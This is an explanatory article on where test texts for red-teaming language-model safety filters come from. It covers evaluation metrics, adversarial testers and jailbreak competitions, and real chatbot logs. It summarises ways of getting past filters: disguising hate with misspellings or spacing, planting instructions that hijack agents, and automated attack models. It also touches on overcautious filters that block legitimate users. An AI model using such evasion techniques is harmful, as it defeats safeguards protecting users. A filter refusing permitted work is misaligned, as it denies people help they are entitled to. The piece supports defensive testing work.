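# Data sources for red-teaming language model safety filters

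## What is a safety filter, and how is one tested?

A safety filter is a program, separate from the language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), that checks the text going into or coming out of the model and labels or blocks what is harmful. Developers usually also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and the filter is a second layer for when that training fails. Red-teaming a filter means deliberately trying to make it fail. Testers feed it harmful texts to see which get through, and harmless ones to see which it wrongly stops. What a test can show depends a good deal on where these texts come from.

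A filter can check the user's prompt before the model answers, or check the model's answer, sometimes while it is still appearing on the screen. Many products do both. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for example, runs prompts and answers through a set of classifiers, and customers can adjust the settings for each separately.

A filter that checks prompts can be tested with prompts alone, but testing one that checks answers requires answers, including harmful ones that a well-trained model seldom writes. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a benchmark of 40 datasets for testing filters, used an "uncensored" model to write about 22,000 answers to harmful questions, half of which were unsafe. Test sets that pair a harmful prompt with the harmful answer it produced are scarce. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap in existing benchmarks, because without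 such pairs it is hard to trace how an obscure prompt leads to a risky answer.

### Three kinds of filter

The simplest kind is the keyword filter, which blocks text containing words or patterns from a fixed list. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a commercial example. Customers can enter up to 10,000 items of at most three words each and can switch on a ready-made profanity list. The filter acts only on exact matches. Keyword filters need little computing power, and anyone can check the list to see why a text was blocked, but they miss threats made of ordinary words that aren't on the list.

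The second kind is a trained classifier. Developers collect thousands of texts, people label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and a training program fits a model to the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from the labeled examples. The classifier usually outputs a score or a level rather than a yes or no. Microsoft's classifiers sort text into four severity levels in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filtering by the classifier's confidence. Someone then has to choose the level at which blocking starts. A trained classifier is fast and can be very accurate, but changing the policy means retraining it, usually on new labels.

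The third kind is a language model that receives the written policy together with the text to be checked, and returns a verdict. The policy can be changed by editing a document, but this kind of filter is slower. *LPG* (2026) found that filters that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict ran more than ten times slower than the alternatives. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples could still be more accurate than its own policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard. For some subjects, the company therefore uses a small classifier to pick out texts that may matter and a slower reasoning model to review them.

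A test of this third kind of filter also measures the wording of its policy, so a score means little without the policy used. Bassani and Sanchez gave one general-purpose model, Mistral-7B, two moderation policies that overlapped heavily in content but differed in wording and structure. On 40 instructions about controversial topics, the share the model caught rose from 30% under the first policy to 87.5% under the second. On 390 questions from another dataset, it fell from 81% to 57%.

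The term "guard model" covers both trained classifiers and language models that read a policy, and the two categories overlap. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was trained on a fixed list of harms, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes how testers can replace that list when they run the model. Shieldstral, a newer guard model in the same comparison, is designed to accept changing policies, and the testers queried it ten times per post, once for each harm label. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a small classifier that takes label descriptions along with the text and handles all the labels in one pass.

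### Did the filter refuse, or the model?

A blocked request and a refused one look much alike to a user, but they are different events for a tester. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, written for developers who build on Claude models, lists three ways a request can be turned away. A classifier can stop the answer partway, and the response then carries a "refusal" marker and usually the category of harm. A check on the input can fail and return an error code. Or the model itself can decline in ordinary sentences. A tester who searches replies for apologetic phrases will find only the model's own refusals, and one who counts error codes will miss the classifier's, because those arrive as technically successful responses.

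*Toward a safer future* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating refusals by the API (the interface through which other programs reach a model) from refusals by the model. In this December article, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' APIs, where filters may be running, and tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to imitate what a motivated attacker would face, but it means that a proprietary model's score may partly reflect a filter, while an open-weight model's score reflects only the model.

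A tester can test a filter without a chatbot by sending texts directly to the filter and comparing its verdicts with labels that people have already assigned. If the filter passes a harmful prompt that the model then refuses, the user is safe, but the filter has still made an error.

Because gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model, OpenAI could test it both as a filter and as a chatbot. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the two sets of results separately, and neither can substitute for the other. As a filter, the larger version labeled 46.3% of texts correctly under every one of several policies at once. As a chatbot facing jailbreaks (prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety rules), it gave safe replies at least 98% of the time in each category.

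### From a test text to a score

In an invented example, a pupil types to a chatbot, "Write a funny note telling the new girl that nobody wants her at our table." The company running the chatbot draws this prompt at random from its log and removes anything that could identify the pupil. Three people then check the prompt against a written policy that forbids help with bullying. Two mark it harmful, and the third takes it for a joke among friends. The majority decides, so the prompt enters the test set labeled "harmful: harassment".

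Next the tester runs the prompt through a filter, here a trained classifier, which returns a harassment score of 0.62. The company blocks anything scoring 0.5 or higher, so the filter flags the prompt. This matches the label, and the tester records a catch. With a threshold of 0.7, the same classifier would have missed it. A keyword filter would most likely have missed it at any setting, since every word in the note is ordinary. If one more reader had thought the note was a joke, the label would have been "harmless" and the catch would have counted as a false alarm. The test result therefore depends on the labellers and the threshold as well as the filter.

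Now suppose the tester repeats this for 1,000 prompts, of which the labellers judged 100 harmful. Each prompt ends in one of four outcomes:

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmful** | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 45 (wrongly flagged) | 855 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from this table:

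- **Recall** is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless texts that the filter wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all texts in the setting that are harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. This filter flags only one harmless prompt in twenty, yet more than a third of the prompts it flags are harmless, because harmless prompts are so much more common than harmful ones. The rarer harmful prompts are, the lower the precision, even if the filter has not changed. Accuracy is even less useful. This filter is right 935 times in 1,000, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 900 times.

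Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). For the table, F1 is about 71%. Another summary, average precision, is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every blocking threshold. It measures how well a filter ranks texts from most to least harmful, without requiring a choice of threshold. Bassani and Sanchez chose not to use it because they found that it put too much weight on precision at the expense of recall. It also requires scores, which some commercial filters do not provide.

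Some test sets cannot provide all of these measures. In *GuardBench*, 19 of the 40 datasets contain only unsafe texts, so they can only be used to measure recall. A filter that blocked every message would score 100% recall on all 19. Bassani and Sanchez therefore advise using such sets to look for weaknesses, not to prove that a filter is strong in general.

### Where the texts come from

Test texts come from four main sources, and many datasets mix them.

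*Adversarial testers* are people who write text meant to fool a filter or model, for pay, for prizes or out of interest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models, draws its attacks from 19 public red-teaming competitions.

*Real-traffic logs* are records of what ordinary users typed to a deployed chatbot and what it answered. Most of those users were not trying to get around its safeguards.

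*User-reported and human-verified abuse* is text that a user reported as abusive or harmful and that a human reviewer then checked against a written policy and labeled.

*Synthetic data* are test texts produced from templates or by a language model. A template might be a sentence with a blank that a program fills with the names of different groups in turn.

You cannot always tell from a published description which of these a dataset is. Bassani and Sanchez label 13 of their 40 datasets as human-written, 15 as written by a language model, three as built from templates and nine as mixed. Their "human-written" label covers both prompts logged from a working chatbot and questions that researchers wrote themselves.

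Social media posts are a further source of data, and researchers have been labelling abusive ones for well over a decade, but they differ from chatbot prompts in how they are written and in the harms they cover. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *TOXICCHAT*, a labelled set of real chatbot prompts, that people on social networks mostly state views, whereas chatbot users ask questions or give instructions. A request for help in insulting someone can be polite, without the open hostility of an insulting post. Bassani and Sanchez left social media datasets out of their benchmark partly because these deal mainly with hate and discrimination, while conversations with a chatbot can also turn to weapons, hacking or self-harm.

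Their results show how much the form of a text can matter. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, caught 64% of a set of 574 harmful statements. It caught 2% of a companion set of 520 harmful instructions, also written by a language model. Llama Guard, a guard model made for chatbots, caught about 81% of the statements and 84% of the instructions. Llama Guard is about sixty times larger, which probably accounts for part of its lead, but size does not explain why Detoxify caught a much smaller share of the instructions than of the statements.

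### What "best corpus" could mean

Whether one corpus (a collection of test texts) is better than another depends on what the tester wants to know, which could be any of at least four things.

A tester who wants to find a filter's worst failures needs a corpus full of difficult cases. A single harmful text that gets through counts as a result, however rare such texts may be in practice. The percentage caught means little, because the texts were chosen for being hard.

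A company about to switch on a filter wants to know how much harm it will miss in an ordinary week and how many harmless users it will block. Estimating this requires a representative sample, meaning texts drawn at random from everything people type where the filter will be used. Most of these texts will be harmless, and the sample may contain no examples of the rarest and most serious harms.

A third aim is coverage, which means including some texts for every category of harm in the policy and every language the product serves. *GuardEval* has 106 categories. Microsoft trained and tested its main text classifiers in eight languages and tells customers who work in others to do their own testing. To get coverage, the tester fills a quota for each category and language, so the mix of texts no longer resembles real use.

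Lastly, a buyer or researcher may only want to know which of two filters is better. Both must then be tested on the same texts under the same policy, and neither should have an advantage from training on similar data. Two of the filters that Bassani and Sanchez compared had trained on ToxicChat's training set. They came first and second on its test set, with F1 scores of about 0.82, while the best of the others reached 0.68. Contamination, where a filter's training data includes test items or close copies of them, is a more direct form of the same problem, and it is why Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private.

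## What do people who attack a filter on purpose contribute?

Adversarial testers supply texts that the filter gets wrong. They can keep rewording a text until the filter fails, whereas a prompt from ordinary use reveals a weakness only if the filter happens to misjudge it. A small team can therefore produce thousands of difficult cases within a few months. Those cases also reflect who wrote them, what the writers were paid for, their instructions and the system they attacked, and any of these can distort a test.

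### Four rounds against a hate classifier

The fullest public account of the method is *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), which used adversarial testers to improve a classifier for online hate. The paper defined hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. The researchers first trained RoBERTa, a small language model of the period, on 11 existing English datasets with 468,928 entries, 22% of them hateful or toxic. Then 20 trained annotators, paid £16 an hour, spent about four months trying to fool it.

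A tester entered a hateful or harmless text and saw at once whether the classifier had labelled it correctly. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputes. After each round, the researchers added the new texts to the training data and trained a new classifier, which the testers attacked in the next round. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. That share is far higher than on real platforms, but a classifier learns better from a balanced set.

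| Round | What the testers did | Entries | Share that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Invented texts freely | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | Worked from a list of known weaknesses | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Adapted material from real hate sites | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | Did the same, each concentrating on one targeted group | 10,152 | 27.7% |

The list for round 2 had ten entries for hateful texts, most of them ways of disguising hate, such as misspellings, spaces between letters, rhetorical questions and friendly-sounding words. It also had twelve kinds of harmless text that a classifier might mistake for hate, including swearing at nobody in particular and quoting abuse to reject it, so the testers were looking for false alarms as well as misses.

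From round 2 onwards, half of the entries were perturbations, which are copies of a text with just enough changed to flip its label. A tester might keep an insult but redirect it from an ethnic group to the local council, or turn a claim that a religious group is dangerous into a denial. These pairs are useful for testing filters because the two texts share most of their words. A filter that flags both is probably reacting to a shared word or topic and missing the change that flipped the label.

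The testers fooled the classifier most often with implied hate. Over rounds 2 to 4, 18.2% of threatening texts fooled it, compared with 46.4% of texts expressing subtle hostility and 55.4% of those praising hateful people, groups or events.

The share of successful attacks halved over the project, but this is a poor measure of progress. The testers became more skilled, so the figures may understate how much the classifier improved. On the other hand, they wrote the perturbations without live feedback, which may explain part of the drop after round 1.

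The results were more striking on HateCheck, a separate test of 3,728 short texts aimed at known weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last, compared with 77% for the best of four older systems. Vidgen and colleagues point out, however, that the round 2 list covered much the same weaknesses as HateCheck. They found only 21 texts that matched HateCheck items once they ignored capitals and punctuation, but the general resemblance is a bigger concern because the classifier had in effect been trained for the test. A high score on HateCheck therefore shows little more than the absence of certain known faults.

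### What went wrong with the texts

The testers' habits caused several problems, most of which were found in round 2. Some testers wrote template sentences, repeating one insult and changing only the group's name. They did this partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate once they had found a weak spot. A classifier learns such a pattern quickly, and the copies all test the same weakness, so the researchers banned templates. Other testers, trying to match their assigned weakness, wrote things that nobody would really post, so the researchers changed the guidance to stress realism.

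The classifier scored well on round 2 texts when every tester's work appeared in both the training set and the test set. When the researchers held some testers out of training, scores on those testers' texts were substantially lower. The classifier had apparently learned the style of particular writers along with the features of hate. From then on, about half of each test set came from people whose writing was not in the training set. Splitting an adversarial corpus at random, without regard to authorship, risks similarly inflated scores.

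The labels also became less certain as the texts became more realistic. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often readers disagree with how often they would disagree if they assigned labels at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures how much readers agree when they label the same texts. It is 1 when they agree fully and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If half the texts in a set are hateful, two readers labelling at random will differ on about half of them. In such a set, an alpha of 0.815 means that the readers differ on about 9% of texts, and an alpha of 0.55 means about 22%. For the original (unperturbed) entries, alpha was 0.815 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4.

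Agreement dropped when testers began to draw on real hate sites. Subtle hostility rose from 15% to 24% of the hateful entries, and people disagree more about subtle hostility than about open insults, so careless checking alone doesn't explain the drop. An alpha of 0.55 is still respectable for hate speech data, but it limits what a test can show. When a filter "fails" on a text that a fifth of readers would label the other way, the label may be wrong.

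### Crowds, experts and competitions

Training 20 people and supervising them daily is only one way to organise the work. Crowd workers recruited online wrote the dataset that Anthropic released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Specialists are the usual choice for subjects such as hacking, and *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI employs them. The third option is an open competition with prizes, and Gray Swan's Arena is the main example.

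| | Crowd workers: Ganguli and colleagues | Experts: Oathout and colleagues | Competition: Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentive** | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | Professional work for clients | Prizes, over $1 million so far |
| **Skill** | Specialist knowledge unknown | Offensive-security skills | Very uneven |
| **Volume** | 38,961 attacks | 1,849 prompts | 8.5 million conversations |
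| **Topics** | Chosen by each worker | Eight kinds of cyberattack capability, 20 tactics | Set by the organiser |

All three groups attacked chatbots or agents, not stand-alone filters, so a tester who wants to reuse their prompts on a filter has to relabel them.

**Crowd workers** produce attacks cheaply. Anthropic's 324 workers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, although engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Because they were paid by the task, some workers took one sentence asking for an insulting word, changed the target and the first letter, and submitted each version as a separate attack. About 50 people produced some 80% of the dataset, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

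The topics were also uneven. When reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common topics were discrimination, offensive language, violence, bullying and non-violent misconduct such as lying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the rarer ones. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, and their own staff found a successful type of role-play attack that the dataset did not contain. They also could not be sure that a worker who asked about explosives or drugs could tell whether the answer was dangerous. The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no.

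Assigning topics to attackers is one way to spread attacks more evenly, though only across the categories that the designers thought to include. In *STAR* (2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, following instructions that a program had assembled from random values for up to five parameters. When an attack concerned a particular demographic group, members of that group judged the result.

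**Experts** cost more per prompt but can test a narrow field in depth. Oathout and colleagues write the list of harms and the scoring rules before anyone starts testing. Their graders judge what the user asked for before reading the model's reply, because a prompt looks more innocent after a harmless reply and more malicious after a dangerous one. This is also the right way to label prompts for an input filter, which doesn't receive the reply. In September 2026, the resulting 1,849 prompts clearly separated six models. The worst, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 44% of them, while every closed model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if the method looks good, but the preparation it describes is sound.

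**Competitions** bring in far more people. Gray Swan's first, in 2024, had 631 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Its November 2026 challenge drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages in 12 days and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at least once. Besides prizes, competitions offer a chance of work. By mid-2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors from among the Arena's participants (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 and a site redesigned to attract people of all backgrounds.

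Competitions also cost little per successful attack. According to Gray Swan (2025), a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute offered $171,800 and produced 62,000 breaks, or under $3 of prize money each. The organisers gave participants 44 harmful behaviours to target, so the contest could not reveal harms outside that list. The total also doesn't show how many different techniques participants found, because one technique can produce many breaks.

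Gray Swan hides the models' identities from participants. It also keeps benchmark items private, which guards against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the labels or looking for near-duplicates. Anthropic published its dataset, so researchers can examine it for templates, but developers can also train on it, which makes it a weak test of a new filter.

Testers' instructions limit what they will find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that participants had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Some received a single vague aim, others a detailed list of harms. The researchers then produced 45 versions of five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's and one from Gray Swan, and gave each version to the same AI attacker, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very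 broad and very specific descriptions of the harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successes, while those with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer.

The attacker was a language model, so these effects may differ in size for human attackers. The more general conclusion that the instructions determine which risks are covered fits the human evidence well. For example, Anthropic's instructions did not mention computer code, and nobody tried attacks involving it.

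### Do attackers write what users write?

Critics often object that adversarial corpora are tailored to fool one particular system, and that they don't resemble what users write. Defenders reply that a worst-case test should contain whatever fools the system. The two objections are separate, and the evidence on them differs.

The best evidence on both comes from outside safety. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some had to fool the model BERT, some had to fool the model ELECTRA, and others had no model to fool. All earned the same base pay, and those with a model to fool earned a bonus for each question that succeeded, which could double their pay if every question did.

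As expected, BERT gave exactly the right answer to none of the test questions that had fooled it. RoBERTa and ELECTRA, trained on the same data, got only 7.3% and 7.5% of those questions right, compared with about 33% of the ordinary workers' questions. Most of what fooled BERT was therefore hard for similar models too, so the complaint about a single target is only partly justified. It is fully justified when someone uses such a set to rank systems, since BERT would come last simply because the workers had targeted it.

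The choice of target also matters in attacks on chatbots and agents. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a Gray Swan competition in which over 400 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants made more than 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. This suggests having adversarial testers attack the strongest filter available.

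One target, even a strong one, may not be enough. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an AI system to attack other models. It often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it practised against one model, but when it practised against nine, it found attacks suited to each, some of which failed on the others. A corpus collected against several different filters should therefore cover more kinds of failure than one collected against a single filter.

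The objection is stronger on realism. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on the questions from each group and compared them. Training on adversarial questions usually helped with other adversarial sets but worsened results on 12 datasets from elsewhere. Keeping only the successful attacks seems to cause much of this harm. RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 41.4% of questions in a standard set after training only on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 51.0% after training on the same number of ordinary questions. It reached 50.6% after training on a random selection of everything the BERT group wrote, whether or not it had fooled the model. These experiments were about training models for question answering, not testing them, but they still give testers a good reason to keep the attacks that failed.

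The hate-speech project's results on texts the classifiers had not trained on suggest the same. The researchers scored each new classifier by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. Retraining on texts that testers freely invented in round 1 raised the score on that round's test set from 45 to 90. But it lowered the score from 66 to 63 on the round 3 test set, which drew on real hate sites and was therefore closer to real abuse.

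After round 2, however, which included perturbations and a list of weaknesses, the score on the round 3 texts jumped to 77, although the classifier had still not seen any of them. Adversarial writing with enough structure can evidently teach a classifier something general. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) supports this. Ordinary data helped a model more at first, but after many rounds adversarial data gave better results on a test set made by experts. Neither study tested its models on a random sample of what people really write, so their everyday performance remains unknown.

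The defenders' reply holds only if the test resembles a real worst case, and many well-known test prompts do not. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that two popular sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are full of openly incriminating phrases that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely use. A filter can catch such prompts by their wording, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle ordinary users or careful attackers.

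A worst-case test also needs a clear account of the attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if the tests are based on a shared, coherent definition of success and of the attackers' goals and constraints. The number of tries alone can greatly change the success rate. In Gray Swan's November competition, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and 26% of participants succeeded at least once. Both figures are correct, so a filter's maker could choose to report the more favorable one.

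The reply therefore works for a tester looking for a filter's worst failures, but not for one estimating its everyday performance. Oathout and colleagues note, for instance, that most people who ask a chatbot for security help are developers, students and defenders. A corpus of attacks leaves out these people, whom an overcautious filter would block.

### People and automated attackers

Software can now do much of this work, and it often produces more successful attacks than people do. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking-style challenges. Users who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those working by hand. Those working by hand were faster on some challenges that called for creative reasoning. However, users chose their own methods, so more skilled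 users may have been more likely to automate. The researchers also had to infer from the logs who was using a program.

Wallace and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving AI attackers the same scenarios that people had faced in a 2025 competition. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target first. GPT-Red, which was trained to write attacks and could test them on the target first, did far better than the humans. The comparison also depends on how many people are counted. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search beat some individual participants on 29 shared scenarios, but the participants together succeeded on all 29.

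A program can find thousands of successful attacks of the same few kinds, so the number of successes does not measure coverage. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss unnatural strings of text that automated methods discover. Some strategies that people have found, such as spreading an attack over several turns of conversation, are hard for automated methods to find. GPT-Red used multi-turn attacks, but its training setup had provided for them. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of new scenarios, or whole classes of attack, that GPT-Red would not produce.

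## What do logs of real chatbot conversations contribute?

Logs of real conversations help testers estimate how often a filter fails in ordinary use, because they record what people type when nobody has asked them to attack anything. They also contain the harmless prompts needed to count false alarms. However, serious harms are rare in these logs, and the few logs researchers can obtain come from unusual groups of users.

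### ToxicChat and the filters of 2023

ToxicChat was an early demonstration of how badly filters could do on real prompts. Lin and colleagues randomly sampled prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation, dropped prompts of fewer than three words and almost everything not in English, and masked personal details. Four researchers labelled the prompts instead of crowd workers, in case some private information remained. The dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic (offensive, sexist, hateful or otherwise undesirable) and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

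The labellers agreed 96% of the time on a trial batch of 720 prompts. But about 93% of the prompts were harmless, and two people who each labelled 93% of them harmless at random would agree on about 87%. If the 96% is an average over pairs of labellers, it corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.7, which is still higher than the 0.55 that the hate-speech project reached on its more realistic texts.

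To save work, the researchers ran many of the prompts through Perspective, a widely used filter trained on user comments from sites such as Wikipedia. They marked anything that scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading it, which covered 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts. In the trial batch, this shortcut would have missed one in 48 toxic prompts, so the full set probably has a few that are wrongly marked as harmless.

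The researchers left the unread prompts out when they tested filters. If anything, this flatters Perspective, since it would certainly miss a toxic prompt that it scores below 0.04. It may also flatter every filter's precision, because a filter could have wrongly flagged some of the omitted prompts. The results, in percent, were poor all the same:

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
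|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| Perspective | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An ordinary average of the two would give OpenAI's filter a score of 48, even though it missed nearly nine in ten toxic prompts. HateBERT caught most of the toxic prompts, but its precision was no better than if it had flagged prompts at random.

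Thresholds account for part of this. Perspective ran at its recommended threshold of 0.7, and a lower one would have caught more toxic prompts. But in the trial batch, no threshold separated toxic from harmless prompts well for either Perspective or OpenAI's filter.

Lin and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on one corpus at a time and tested each version on ToxicChat. Training on hateful tweets gave an F1 of 18.6, training on online comments gave 28.4, and training on ToxiGen, a corpus written by the language model GPT-3, gave 30.5. ConvAbuse, which comes from conversations with three older chat systems, gave 51.6. A mix of six outside corpora gave only 42.7, while ToxicChat's own training half gave 72.1. That half was not especially large, so size does not explain its lead.

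ToxicChat's training half had an advantage over the other training data because it came from the same website and the same fortnight as the test half. The two halves may also have shared near-copies of popular jailbreaks, which would help explain why the version trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5% of jailbreaks but only 68.7% of toxic prompts overall. The experiment therefore shows that training on chatbot prompts helps with similar prompts, but it does not show how well the result would carry over to another chatbot.

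### How do current guard models do on it?

Newer filters do much better on ToxicChat, though many still do poorly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested fifteen guard models on it, including its own. F1 ranged from 0.18 for the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 to 0.61 for Shieldstral, and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.26. The same models scored between 0.71 and 0.87 on prompts from Aegis-2.0, another public test set.

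General-purpose reasoning models had already done better. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that six of its models scored between 75.9% and 81.3% on ToxicChat, with gpt-oss-safeguard just under 80%. OpenAI gave these models a short policy written by hand for the test, whereas Oblakov and colleagues ran each guard model with its own published prompt, which carried its own definition of harm. Some of the guard models' apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about what counts as toxic. Training on ToxicChat, which has been public since 2023, could also have raised any of these scores. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 3.2% of the dataset overlapped with their model's training data.

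### How OpenAI sampled its own traffic

A company that runs a popular model can sample its own users' texts. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI did this to train its moderation filter. The team drew a large random batch of texts, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest version of the filter. It then chose texts for people to label through three parallel streams:

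- **Random:** texts drawn without regard to their score, so that part of the data kept the same mix as real traffic.
- **High-score:** texts drawn at random from those that scored above a threshold in some category of harm.
- **Uncertainty:** texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the filter was least sure.

Finally, the team weighted each group of texts by the square root of its size so that large sources did not crowd out small ones. A group with 10,000 texts would get ten times as many places in the mix as a group with 100, rather than a hundred times as many.

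Markov and colleagues compared this method, a form of active learning, with random sampling alone. Both methods started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran for three rounds. In each round, the current filter scored 500,000 production texts, and people labelled about 2,000 of them.

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 times |
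| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 times |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 times |

The largest gain, for threatening hate, is also the least certain. If the percentages cover all three rounds, or about 6,000 texts for each method, then random sampling found only about two examples and active learning about 40. One more or one fewer random example would change the multiplier a great deal. The gain for sexual content is much more certain because random sampling found about 90 examples.

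Production texts were also valuable for training. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public texts had an average precision of only 0.06 for self-harm on production texts. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.09, and then adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.62. For hate, the corresponding figures were 0.42, 0.55 and 0.84. Markov and colleagues think the public data did poorly because production texts were usually much longer and often included worked examples for the model to imitate.

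A corpus collected this way is risky as a test set because the filter's own scores partly determined what went into it. A harmful text that the filter scores near zero can enter only through the random stream. In an invented example, a filter scores 500,000 logged prompts and flags 10,000. Labellers read 1,000 of the flagged prompts and find 400 harmful, then read 1,000 of the other 490,000 and find five. Among the prompts they read, the filter caught 400 of 405 harmful ones, a recall of 99%. But each flagged prompt they read represents ten, and each unflagged one 490. The better estimate is 4,000 caught and 2,450 missed, a recall of 62%.

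Even that estimate is uncertain because it depends on five prompts. It would be 73% if the labellers had found three and 54% if they had found seven. A tester who uses a log selected this way needs to know each text's chance of selection and have a large enough random stream.

### How many prompts does a rare harm require?

Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hate involving threats in 0.017%. The expected number of random prompts that labellers must read is the number of harmful examples wanted divided by their prevalence. For 100 examples of threatening hate, that is:

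100 ÷ 0.00017 ≈ 590,000 prompts

Finding 100 examples of self-harm would require reading 250,000 prompts. At twenty seconds a prompt, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read 590,000, and the result would still be a modest test. If a filter caught 80 of the 100 examples, the 95% margin of error on its recall would be about eight percentage points. With ten examples and the same recall, it would be about 25 points.

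At the same prevalence, a random sample the size of ToxicChat would contain one or two prompts with threatening hate on average, and about 18% of such samples would contain none. So a filter could do very well on a representative sample while missing every such threat. If OpenAI's 22-fold gain held, labellers would need to read roughly 26,000 prompts instead of 590,000, but those prompts would have the selection problem described above.

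### The public logs

Most researchers have no production traffic, so they rely on two public collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from the Vicuna demo and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. It may share some prompts with ToxicChat, which drew on the Vicuna demo during an overlapping period.

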